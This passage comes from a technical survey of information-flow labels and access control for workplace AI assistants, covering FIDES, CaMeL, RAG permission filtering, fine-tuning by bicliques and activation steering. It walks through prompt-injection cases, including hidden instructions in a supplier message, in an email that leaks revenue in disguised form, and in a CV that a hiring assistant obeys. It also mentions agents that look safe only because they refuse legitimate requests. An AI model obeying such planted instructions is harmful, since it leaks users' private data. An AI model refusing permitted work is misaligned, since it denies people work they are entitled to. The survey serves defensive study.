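Almost all the implicit-flow alarms (845) concerned errors that might interrupt the program after it had examined a secret. For example, the login code checks whether a username is valid on the system and then creates a list to hold some data. If the length of the list were negative, the program would crash, and an outsider could infer from the crash that the check had succeeded. The length is never negative, because it comes from the size of existing data, but JLift could not establish that and so raised an alarm.

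King and colleagues chose code that handles secrets directly because they expected it to contain many real implicit leaks. Ordinary office software could well produce a higher proportion of false alarms. King and colleagues suspected that most tools ignored implicit flows because of the work of sorting through false alarms. More than a decade later, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues still presented cost-effective analysis as a problem that needed attention in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019).

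### Why adoption was slow

Besides the problems of speed and false alarms, information flow control was hard for programmers to adopt. *Information flow control for secure web sites*, the doctoral thesis that proposed Flume, says that earlier systems with decentralized labels required a major change in how programmers work and did not fit their existing tools. Flume reduced this burden but did not remove it, as the missing wiki features show.

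No single kind of system covered everything. *Laminar*, which combines the two main approaches, explains that labels built into a programming language don't protect data once it reaches a file or a network connection. An operating system can control files and network connections but is inefficient at tracking data inside a program.

TaintDroid won a Hall of Fame award in 2020 from SIGOPS, an association of operating systems researchers. But few ordinary phone users would have installed it, because that required replacing the phone's built-in software. Its developers also had to adapt it to new versions of Android.

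SELinux added mandatory access control to Linux, with an administrator setting the policy for the whole machine. Krohn and colleagues argued that when a server runs many programs from outside suppliers, no administrator can understand the security needs of every one. A firm that wants central rules for thousands of shared folders faces much the same problem, because the detailed knowledge is spread among the people who own the files.

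### What carries over to assistants

HiStar's treatment of the virus scanner is the most applicable to AI assistants, because a language model could take the scanner's place without anyone having to understand the model. But the model must not also decide when to lift the label. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that many AI agents make the model part of the trusted code, which they compare to protecting a computer's memory with a hardware switch that works only some of the time.

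Releasing the result is also harder for an assistant. The scanner reports on a user's files to that user, while an assistant often writes several paragraphs for other people. A 110-line program can't determine whether a paragraph reveals something private. An assistant could avoid this problem by settling the destination first, as in Flume's rule for editing pages. If Dana's assistant began with the team's label, it could read the project plan and send the team a summary. It could also open the finance email, but after that it could no longer write to the team.

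Information flow control may be easier to adopt in AI assistants than it was in operating systems and phones, because a company that makes an assistant also controls the software connecting the model to its tools. It can add checks there without rewriting the email program or the file server. This works less well for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, because the same click can open a menu or send a message. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a design called ceLLMate that instead checks the browser's requests to websites, which show what the clicks do.

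Tracking data step by step does not carry over to language models. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a value through the code, and TaintDroid can do so automatically because each instruction's inputs are known. Nobody can yet say with certainty which parts of a language model's context produced a given sentence. King and colleagues hoped better analysis would reduce false alarms by ruling out events that could never happen, but an agent has no fixed program to analyze.

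TaintDroid could not track data inside some of Android's built-in libraries, so it let them run and then labeled the results using what its designers knew about each library. An assistant cannot track data inside a language model either, so it has to label the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in the context. TaintDroid also lost track of data that left the phone and came back in a server's reply. Many assistants send their context to a model on a remote server, so the software that receives the answer has to restore the labels.

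## How labels can be tracked through a language-model assistant

Most designs for labeled assistants follow the conservative rule and label whatever the model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. This causes label creep, and the designs differ mainly in how they try to limit it.

### The FIDES loop

An ordinary assistant works in a loop. Each time the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model answers the user. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that adds labels to this loop. Every label has a confidentiality part, which can be a set of permitted readers, and an integrity part, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Joining two labels keeps only the readers that both allow, and the result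 is untrusted if either label is.

In Dana's case, the context label starts out as public and trusted, because FIDES treats the user's own messages that way by default. The search tool then returns three items, each with its own label. A file's reader set can come from its access list. An email's can come from its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it more widely. As each item enters the conversation, the software joins its label to the context label. Suppose that the director can read the plan and that the firm trusts its own files and internal mail:

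| The model reads | Who may read the item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | anyone | anyone, trusted |
| Project plan | the whole team and the director | the team and the director, trusted |
| Finance email | Dana and the director | Dana and the director, trusted |
| Supplier's message | Dana and the supplier | Dana only, untrusted |

When the model generates a call to email the team, the call and the text in it both take the context label. Before the tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and refuses any call that violates it. The model receives the refusal as a message, so the assistant can try another way to finish the task. If the call goes ahead, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. The model therefore can't remove a label by saving text to a file and reading it back.

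Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows the assistant to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the details of the action rest on trusted sources. The second allows it to send data only if every recipient, meaning every addressee of an email or every member of a group chat, is in the data's reader set.

Each policy leaves a gap when used alone. The first allows the assistant to release restricted data as long as nothing untrusted influenced the release, which Costa and colleagues call a form of robust declassification. The second stops the assistant from sending anything to people who are not allowed to read it, but does not prevent the supplier's hidden instruction from taking control of the assistant.

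*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, lets a tool send data if it satisfies either policy. That is reasonable for a firm worried mainly about prompt injection, but it would not help Dana. If the assistant had read only the plan and the finance email, the context would still be trusted, and the first policy would let it send details of the redundancies to the team. The rule treats any release from a trusted context as intentional, but Dana asked for a project summary and never decided to tell anyone about staffing. To prevent wrong-recipient failures, the software has to check that the recipients are allowed to read the data, even when every source is trusted.

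FIDES also does not normally check the assistant's final answer, since it goes to the user who asked. In a workspace shared by five people, that answer is a sink like any other. Costa and colleagues note that designers can cover it by placing the check earlier in the loop. A related design, *SPA* (2026), checks each item it displays against a policy for the display.

### Replying to Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post for developers, gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an assistant to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but may not see them yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes has the reader set

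{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out.

The software doesn't need to check whether the reply mentions sales, so it blocks hints and paraphrases too. It also blocks unrelated replies, such as one about lunch. The assistant can't answer Priya either, because Priya is not in {Alex}. After reading the two routine emails together, it cannot answer either of them alone. It could avoid this by using a fresh context for each email and answering the first before opening the second.

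When the assistant must ask for approval, labels can make the request more specific than an ordinary approval preview. A Microsoft sample policy for posting to a Teams channel looks up the channel's current members and lists those who would be seeing the information for the first time. But it follows the either-or rule, so it gives no warning if the context is trusted.

### How quickly the readers run out

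Suppose Dana has 100 colleagues, and a random 60% of them can read any given file, independently of the other files. On average, about 8 colleagues (100 × 0.6⁵) can read a summary of five files, and about 0.6 can read a summary of ten. Dana would be the only permitted reader of more than half of the ten-file summaries.

This is too pessimistic for work within one department, because colleagues' permissions overlap. It may be too optimistic for a question that draws on several departments, since a personnel file and an engineering file may have no reader in common except the person asking.

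Files that turn out to be irrelevant also count toward the session's label, as does everything the model read for earlier questions in a long chat. *APPA* (2026) proves that, without some way to recover, the label can only become more restrictive as the model reads, until further reading can add no more restrictions.

Dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context, slows the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. They generated random tasks made up of tool calls that depended on one another, marked some of the calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

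Agents that could pass results directly to each other did best, because a go-between picks up the label of everything it relays. In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement, and connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread of labels. Using more agents did too, but in the best-connected systems the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

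No arrangement prevented the problem entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that assistants also need declassification. Their simulation had only two labels, sensitive and not sensitive, so it can't show how fast the overlapping reader sets of a real office would shrink.

### Keeping text away from the model

Costa and colleagues' main remedy is to keep restricted text out of the context. When a tool returns something that would tighten the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the content when it runs the call. To forward three emails to a colleague, for instance, the model calls a tool that fetches the emails and then passes the variable to the messaging tool. The emails' text never enters the context, so instructions hidden in it can't affect what the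 model does next. The content keeps its own label, which the software checks before sending the content.

FIDES hides only as much data as necessary. If the firm trusts the dates on its emails but not the text, the model can see the dates while the subjects and bodies stay in variables.

Writing a summary is harder because a model has to read the text. Costa and colleagues use a quarantined model for this, following a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. The main model writes a question and names the variables needed to answer it. The quarantined model reads their contents, and its answer goes into a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the context label and the labels on those variables. An attacker's text can still corrupt the answer, for example by making the summary empty, but the quarantined model can't send anything because it has no tools.

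Dana's assistant can therefore finish the job by having the quarantined model summarize only the project plan and sending the result to the team, even though the finance email is in another variable. A summary of both would still correctly fail the check. But the main model has to select which variable to leave out, and in FIDES it does not have access to the policies. In PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' version, the model has both the labels and the policies and can plan around them.

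However, neither system, as tested, would have done this for Dana. Both moved text into variables only if it was untrusted. The finance email came from a trusted colleague, so it would have gone straight into the context. The design also permits hiding text based on its reader set, and a system must use that option to prevent accidental disclosure.

Some tasks require the main model to read hidden text. If Dana asks the assistant to do everything on a list that arrived by email, the model has to see the list to know which tools to call. It can open the variable that holds the list, but then the text and its label enter the context. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the text as trusted before opening it. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten tasks that each need a trusted context, so one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. However, the user has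 to notice anything wrong with the email, and an instruction in white type on a white background is easy to miss.

Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar one-time declassification for private data and left it out. They preferred to ask about each message, because whether it is right to reveal something depends on the situation. This seems right for the finance email, since Dana might want to discuss it with the director, and blanket permission would also allow sharing it with the team.

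### Answers of limited size

The main model often needs only one fact from the hidden text, such as whether any of the emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes/no answer or a choice from a fixed list by controlling which words it can generate. The system then adds the type of answer to the label. The types form their own lattice, with yes/no at the bottom, a choice from a list above it and free text at the top. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction.

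A choice among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, however much the model read before choosing. *L3M* (2026) uses this limit in a design where an agent without access to private data writes a menu and an agent with access picks one item from it. If the menu has 256 items, the choice reveals at most eight bits.

The limit applies to each answer, though, so repeated questions can reveal more. Like the supplier's 20 page loads, 20 yes/no answers can pick out one value among a million. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this problem in an adaptation of FIDES that operates a computer's screen. A main model that could read yes/no values might eventually learn everything about the screen by asking repeatedly, so the researchers capped the number of steps.

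Even one answer can reveal most of a secret, such as whether the finance email announces redundancies. Short answers therefore protect better against injected instructions than against leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that when a policy automatically accepts small values, a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell an intended release from a leak. Their system requires an explicit command for every endorsement, so a reviewer can find them all. Costa and colleagues left type-limited answers out of the version of FIDES they tested, because most of their test tasks did not need them.

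### Writing the program first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model commit to a plan before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it.

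In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A hostile message can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The interpreter carries these labels along as the program runs. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. A policy for this task could refuse to send to any address that came from an untrusted source.

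CaMeL's records would lead to the same refusal as FIDES's labels for a summary based on both the plan and the finance email. But CaMeL tracks each value separately and has no context label that can become more restrictive over time. If the program made one summary from the plan and another from the finance email, the first could still go to the team.

Writing the program in advance makes the assistant less flexible. The program can contain branches, but only ones the model anticipated. A request like "deal with my unanswered emails" is hard to program in advance, since the right steps depend on what the emails say. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the main model in FIDES can read the data and change its plan, though reading the data makes its context label more restrictive.

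Christodorescu and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can check a program. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool that checks a CaMeL program before it runs by examining the paths it could take. The tool can enforce rules about the whole sequence of actions, such as requiring the assistant to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It cannot determine how many times a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number and may reject some safe programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, because Python features such as error handling make it hard to establish where information can go.

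### What the designers have proved

Costa and colleagues establish that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, a confidentiality guarantee that Schoepe and colleagues defined for taint tracking. The definition involves replaying steps with different secrets, and in FIDES those steps are the assistant's tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat the model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

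The formal definition treats the conversation as part of the program, not as data. Suppose the model reads a secret file and copies a sentence from it into a public post. In the replay, that sentence stays the same when the file changes, so the copying does not count as a leak under the definition. FIDES would still stop the post because its labeling rule is stricter than the definition and applies the context label to everything the model writes after reading the file.

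The context label also catches many implicit flows. In the earlier example, the invitation left out the two people who were about to lose their jobs. The model wrote the recipient list and the text after reading the finance email, so both would carry that email's label, and FIDES would not send the invitation to the department. But the assistant can still leak information by choosing between documents it is allowed to send. For example, variables might hold two documents that the whole team may read. If the assistant sends one when the email announces redundancies and the other when it does not, either document passes the reader check, and the team can work out what the email said about redundancies. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the assistant's tool calls may learn something from its decisions.

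Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. In their view, it would essentially forbid an assistant to call any tool that might write public data after it has called one that might read a secret. This is a fair description of an assistant with one continuous conversation, because anything it does later could depend on what it has read.

Other designs keep those dependencies separate. In *SPA*, the model writes a plan first, and every step inside a branch gets the label of the data that determined which branch to take. The choice between the two documents would then carry the finance email's label. Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in a small language they designed for assistants, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. In their language, an assistant can make a temporary copy of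 the conversation, read restricted text there, and discard the copy, keeping only a labeled result. If the assistant never uses that result to decide what to do in the main conversation, its later actions there can't depend on the restricted text, so there is no reason to forbid them.

Garby and colleagues' theorem also covers models whose output is partly random. Changing the secrets must not change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, though it may affect whether the program finishes. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, has checked the theorem. An assistant they built this way remained usable on simulated banking tasks, so noninterference may reduce usability less than Costa and colleagues expected, at least for tasks that divide neatly into separate conversations.

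CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. The interpreter misses leaks that occur when a program skips an assignment, the weakness that Fenton's example exposed in the 1970s. Information can also escape when a program fails and the model writes a new one, because CaMeL does not track what the failure reveals.

### The objection that labels explode

Some researchers doubt that labels can remain useful once a language model is involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, calls the problem "label explosion". In this extreme form of label creep, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

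This is a strong objection to an assistant that keeps everything in one long conversation. Variables, separate conversations and short sessions weaken it because they keep data with different labels apart. A restrictive label is also justified when the output might depend on the secret. But strict labels are of little use if they trigger so many approval requests that people approve them all without reading them.

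The position paper suggests graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) implements a version of this. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. GIF calculates how much small changes to the numbers for one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next word. If the probabilities hardly move, little information is flowing from that passage.

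To express the result in bits, Štorek and colleagues approximate the model's behavior near the current text by a noisy linear channel. The information such a channel can carry has an exact formula,

½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

where the matrix A describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the output, τ sets the size of the changes, and I is the identity matrix.

The example given for GIF is a hiring assistant told to recommend only people with at least five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript submits a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the firm's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A conservative label would record only that the assistant had read an untrusted CV, which is also true of every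 honest application. The best argument for the graded score is that it distinguishes this case from the honest ones.

Štorek and colleagues used Lean to check a proof that their measure does not understate the flow. The proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, and it applies only to very small changes around one particular text, which excludes a change such as replacing "two redundancies" with "none". Someone also has to decide how many bits are too many. A threshold high enough to allow ordinary work could miss a one-bit secret, and small flows can add up over many messages.

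Other methods try to work out which inputs an output actually used and drop the labels of the rest. In one test, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate might be acceptable for catching accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

Costa and colleagues describe an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that uses such estimates more safely. It estimates which inputs influenced the answer, then runs the model again with only those inputs and labels the new answer accordingly. If the estimate is wrong, the answer may be worse, but its label still covers every input to the second run. Dana's assistant could read all three items, conclude that only the plan matters, and write the summary again from the plan alone. Only the choice of which items to keep could still leak information, at most three bits for three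 items.

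## Access lists applied to retrieval and fine-tuning

An assistant cannot pass on a document it has never read. Workplace products therefore rely heavily on files' existing access lists to decide what may enter the model's context or training data. Comparing a name with a list is quick and exact, but it helps only if the list is current and the software checks the right people.

### Filtering the search

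To make a firm's files searchable, software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The assistant converts a user's question the same way and fetches the passages with the closest numbers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The easiest way to enforce permissions is to search everything and then remove the passages the asker isn't allowed to read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that this approach spends most of the search effort on passages the asker can't use, and misses permitted passages unless the search fetches many extra results. Suppose a trainee is allowed to read 5% of the firm's passages, and that permission is unrelated to relevance. An average of one of the 20 closest passages would pass the filter, so the search would have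 to fetch about 200 to return ten.

Filtering after retrieval is also fragile, because the forbidden passages have already left the index and only the filter keeps them from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the method as insufficient on its own. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs that occur in such filters. Across 1,000 queries, 0.2% leaked data when application code did the filtering after retrieval, and none did when the database applied the access rule to each row. The 0.2% depends on the simulated bugs, so it is not an estimate of how often real products leak.

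The alternative is to store each passage's access list in the index and search only the passages that the asker, or a group the asker belongs to, may read. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, can do this. Microsoft says the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results if it can't complete the permission check. However, changing one folder's permissions means rewriting the list on every passage from that folder. A firm can also build a separate index for each role, which needs no filter but stores a passage shared by ten roles ten times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an insurance office that stores lists in the index, filters again after the search and keeps a separate index for the most restricted files.

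Some systems have no usable access list, so they ask a language model to judge whether a passage suits the asker's role. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85% accuracy this way on synthetic roles and documents, which its developers acknowledge is not yet good enough to deploy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defenses, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of the cases it should have when the question did not name the project. Systems that have a usable list therefore have little reason to replace it with a language model's judgment.

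### Out-of-date permissions

An access list in an index is a copy and can be out of date, like the hourly copies in OpenAI's sync apps. Microsoft (2026) warns of the same problem in a design for indexing SharePoint, its file-sharing service, where the copy stays out of date until the next indexing run. Filtering again after the search does not help if the second filter reads the same copy.

Changes in group membership can also leave permissions out of date. Suppose the salary folder is open to the personnel group, and Lee moves from personnel to sales. The folder's access list has not changed, so software that checks only for changed files finds nothing to update. Lee can still find the salaries if the index stored the names of the group's members, or if the assistant is still using the groups it looked up when Lee signed in that morning.

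The remedy is to recheck each result at the source, using current access lists and memberships, just before the text enters the context. *MMLA* (2026) proves for one memory design that no outdated content gets through, however old the index is, if the system revalidates every result against the current record. A stale index can still slow the system down or make it miss things, such as a file someone has just shared. The recheck covers only the few passages the model is about to read, so it should take much less work than keeping the whole index current to the second.

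*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also recommends a check at this point, which would remove individual names or trade secrets from a passage that the user is allowed to read only in part. None of these measures removes text that the assistant read earlier and still has in a long chat.

### Checking everyone involved

Even a perfect filter with up-to-date access lists would give Dana's assistant the finance email, because Dana is allowed to read it. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that the software should confirm that everyone in the interaction, not just the user, is allowed to read a document before the model uses it.

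The main example is an attack on an email assistant. Alice's mailbox contains a project's revenue, which she may read but Bob may not. Bob can't access the mailbox, but he can email Alice. He writes to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to look up the revenue. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches the mailbox with her permissions, finds the figure and includes it in the reply in disguised form. Alice reads the draft, which looks harmless, and sends it.

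Every check on Alice's access passes, since she may read both messages and write to Bob. Human review fails because Alice can judge only what the draft appears to say. Bhatt and colleagues describe the attack step by step but give no success rate.

They don't expect software that detects malicious instructions to solve the problem, because a legitimate request could be worded identically. Alice's manager, for example, might email to ask for the same revenue figure. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer, and an access list can determine whether that person may see it. In their design, a document may inform a reply to Bob only if Alice and Bob may both read it. If Bob copied in Charlie, Charlie must have access too, and for a shared document the check covers everyone who can open it. When a document fails the check, an assistant that shows Alice its drafts must get her explicit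 consent to use it, and one that sends messages by itself must leave it out. Asking for consent could work better than having Alice review a draft, because the assistant can name the document and the person who would learn from it.

This is the reader-set check from label-based designs, applied when the system reads data rather than when it sends it. Bhatt and colleagues say that disguised content can subvert the policies in CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that plans before reading. That criticism is right about filters that inspect wording, but it is less convincing against CaMeL's labels, which depend on where a value came from and don't change when the text is disguised. A CaMeL policy that compared those labels with the recipients would refuse to send the revenue to Bob.

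For Dana's request, the rule admits the project plan and excludes the finance email. It also excludes the supplier's message, which the team can't read, so the hidden instruction never reaches the model. This protection is partly luck, because a message the supplier sent to the whole team would pass the check. A hidden instruction in that message could then cause the assistant to load a web address containing project data. To prevent this, the software would have to treat the web server as another participant.

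The rule also requires the assistant to know the participants before it searches. If Dana asks for a private summary and later decides to send it to the team, the finance email is already in the context, and the system could detect the leak only if the text carried a label. Similarly, a colleague who gains access to a shared document next month can read whatever the assistant wrote there today.

### Models trained on company files

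Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents, for example to teach it how a firm writes its contracts. The firm can no longer filter those documents for each user, because their content is now part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A model trained on personnel files may reveal pay policy to anyone who uses it, perhaps in a paraphrase that a search for copied text would miss.

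Bhatt and colleagues reject several partial remedies, including removing names from the training files and scanning the model's answers. The most rigorous is differential privacy, which adds randomness to the training so that no single record affects the result much. If D and D′ are training sets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible models, the guarantee is

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

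where a smaller ε means less leakage. But company secrets rarely sit in a single record. If 50 documents discuss the redundancies, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from e^ε to e^(50ε). With ε = 1, that is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which amounts to no protection. Making ε small enough to compensate would add so much randomness that the model would learn little of use.

The method instead gives the model only to users who may read every document in its training data. In Denning's lattice, the model's label is the join of the labels on everything it learned from. The proof is almost immediate, since all the private content in the model comes from documents its users could already open. The proof assumes that the starting model was public and that the access lists are right.

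Training a model on every document would satisfy the rule, but nobody might be allowed to use the model. To find a better choice, Bhatt and colleagues draw the access lists as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other and a line from each person to each document they may read. A biclique in this graph is a set of people and a set of documents where every person may read every document. For any biclique, the rule permits the firm to train a model on those documents and give it to those people.

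Suppose there are four documents with these access lists:

- d1: A, B, C
- d2: A, B
- d3: B, C
- d4: A, B, D

Training on all four documents produces a model that only B may use. No document is open to all four people, so a model for everyone would have no training data. Bhatt and colleagues score each biclique by its number of lines, which is the number of people times the number of documents. Their method takes each access list in turn, collects every document that all the people on it may read, and then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents.

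| Starting list | Documents they may all read | People who may read all of those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | d1 | A, B, C | 3 |
| A, B | d1, d2, d4 | A, B | 6 |
| B, C | d1, d3 | B, C | 4 |
| A, B, D | d4 | A, B, D | 3 |

The best choice is to train on d1, d2 and d4 and give the model to A and B.

Finding the highest-scoring biclique is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The shortcut in the table is fast, but it is guaranteed to find the best answer only if some document's list exactly matches the best set of people. For example, if three documents are open to {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, the method reaches a score of 3 from each starting list. It misses the better option of training on all three documents for A and B, which scores 6. Bhatt and colleagues expect such misses to be uncommon in companies, where a few lists usually cover many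 files. Any biclique the method finds is safe, so a miss makes the model less useful but does not expose restricted documents.

A bigger weakness is that the score counts every document equally. The winning model lacks d3, even if d3 is the only document that explains how the firm prices its bridges. The researchers suggest giving important documents or people more weight. If the administrator already knows who needs the model, the software skips the search and selects every document that all of those people may read.

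An assistant can also use a fine-tuned model in a conversation with several people, but only if everyone involved is allowed to read all the model's training documents and anything it retrieves. If Bob works for another company, such a model probably doesn't exist, and the assistant has to use a general-purpose one.

### Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft uses their initial method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own files. They don't say how many documents or employees the resulting models cover.

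According to Microsoft, the person building a model with Copilot Tuning selects SharePoint files and the groups that should be able to use the model. Copilot Tuning leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would let it include more files. Only members of the chosen groups may use the model.

The rule is harder to maintain after training. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the product copies the selected files and records their access lists at the time of tuning. The copy is not updated when the files change, and it is not covered by the originals' data loss prevention rules, which restrict where their contents may go. The owner of the tuned assistant can change who it is shared with at any time, and the guide does not mention checking the new sharing list against the training files' access lists. Microsoft promises elsewhere that tuned assistants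 return only information their users may access. If an employee loses access to one training file, keeping that promise means either withdrawing the model from that employee or retraining it without the file.

The product has also stayed fairly small. In spring 2026 it was still in early access, for organizations with at least 5,000 Copilot licenses. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, tuning through the existing templates would pause on August 20, 2026 for a move to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants. Models that customers had already tuned would keep working, and the replacement's general release was due to begin in December.

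### Steering the model by permission

In two papers with largely the same authors, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China have tried to make the model itself respect permissions. They work on its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, gave a model the same question and documents with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and compared the activations. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In one model, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a matrix R that picks out a small set of such directions, and adjusts the model's activation h to

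h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh

Here z is the part of the activation that lies in those directions, z′ is a version the system has learned for the user's permission level, and α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the model is unchanged.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. It averages the model's activations on sample questions to get an "anchor" for each department, such as finance or legal. If a new question produces activations close to the anchor for the user's department, the model answers normally. If the activations are very far from that anchor, the model refuses. At distances in between, the system shifts the activations towards the user's anchor and away from those of other departments.

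Both papers compare steering with simply writing the rules in the prompt:

| Test | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Sun and colleagues: answers that leaked, Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Sun and colleagues: leaks under attack, Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: violation rate, three models | 2.5–4.7% | 1.8–3.3% | 0.5–0.9% |
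| Zhang and colleagues: successful attacks, three models | 89.4–91.7% | 27.8–31.0% | 8.4–10.1% |

Sun and colleagues' result is impressive because the restricted medical and business records were already in the context, and the steered models still answered accurately about the fields the user was allowed to see. An access list for whole documents can't distinguish between fields. Zhang and colleagues' violation rate is less informative, since it counts terms restricted to other departments and could miss a paraphrase. It was under 5% even with no rules. Their attack figures matter more, because if each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, an employee who tried ten different prompts would have a 58% chance of getting through at least once.

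All these tests used small models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions on synthetic data. Sun and colleagues say PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and recommend using it in addition to ordinary access control. That seems the right use for it, especially for documents that mix permitted and restricted details. The result of an access list check doesn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and a document kept out of the context can't leak through a clever prompt.

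### Whether enough remains to be useful

Checking every participant's access may leave the assistant with very little to read. Bhatt and colleagues did not measure how much worse this makes its answers, so for now readers have to judge this objection by how offices share files.

Within a team, the loss is probably modest. If Dana's colleagues keep their work in a shared folder, they can all read most of what a project summary needs, and the rule mainly removes items that should not be in it. The rule can also make the assistant more useful than a check at the moment of sending, which might block a finished summary because the model had read one private email. The summary may still mislead by omission. Without the finance email, the assistant might report that the project is fully staffed, and Dana would have to catch the mistake.

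Correspondence with outsiders is much harder. Suppose a customer asks when the steel will arrive. Dana would normally just tell them, but the date is in an internal schedule that the customer can't open. The access list covers the whole document, even when a person would share one fact from it. Under the strict rule, an assistant that sends its own replies can't give the date, and one that shows drafts has to ask Dana for consent, perhaps for nearly every customer email. A firm could reduce these requests by keeping a folder of facts that somebody has cleared for customers, which is declassification in advance.

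For shared workspaces, *Harness-MU* (2026) plans a separate response for each user based on that user's authorization. Each response either shares the material or declines and offers help with something less sensitive. The system's instructions forbid hints such as "only another user can access this", because a refusal can itself reveal who has access. The drawback is that colleagues in the same conversation may read different answers.

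Any test of these designs has to count completed work as well as leaks, since a filter that retrieved nothing would never leak. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about assistants that look safe because they refuse legitimate requests. In its experiments, privacy could also deteriorate over a long conversation, even when the model handled isolated access decisions well. Checking the access list at every turn would help, but someone who joins a shared chat can still ask about what the assistant read before they joined, unless the software starts a fresh context when the group changes.

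## Tests of label-based assistants against prompt injection

The proofs for FIDES and related designs show which flows cannot happen if the labels are right, but not whether the working software carries out its checks correctly or how many ordinary tasks it refuses. Researchers have measured both, mostly with a benchmark called AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo works

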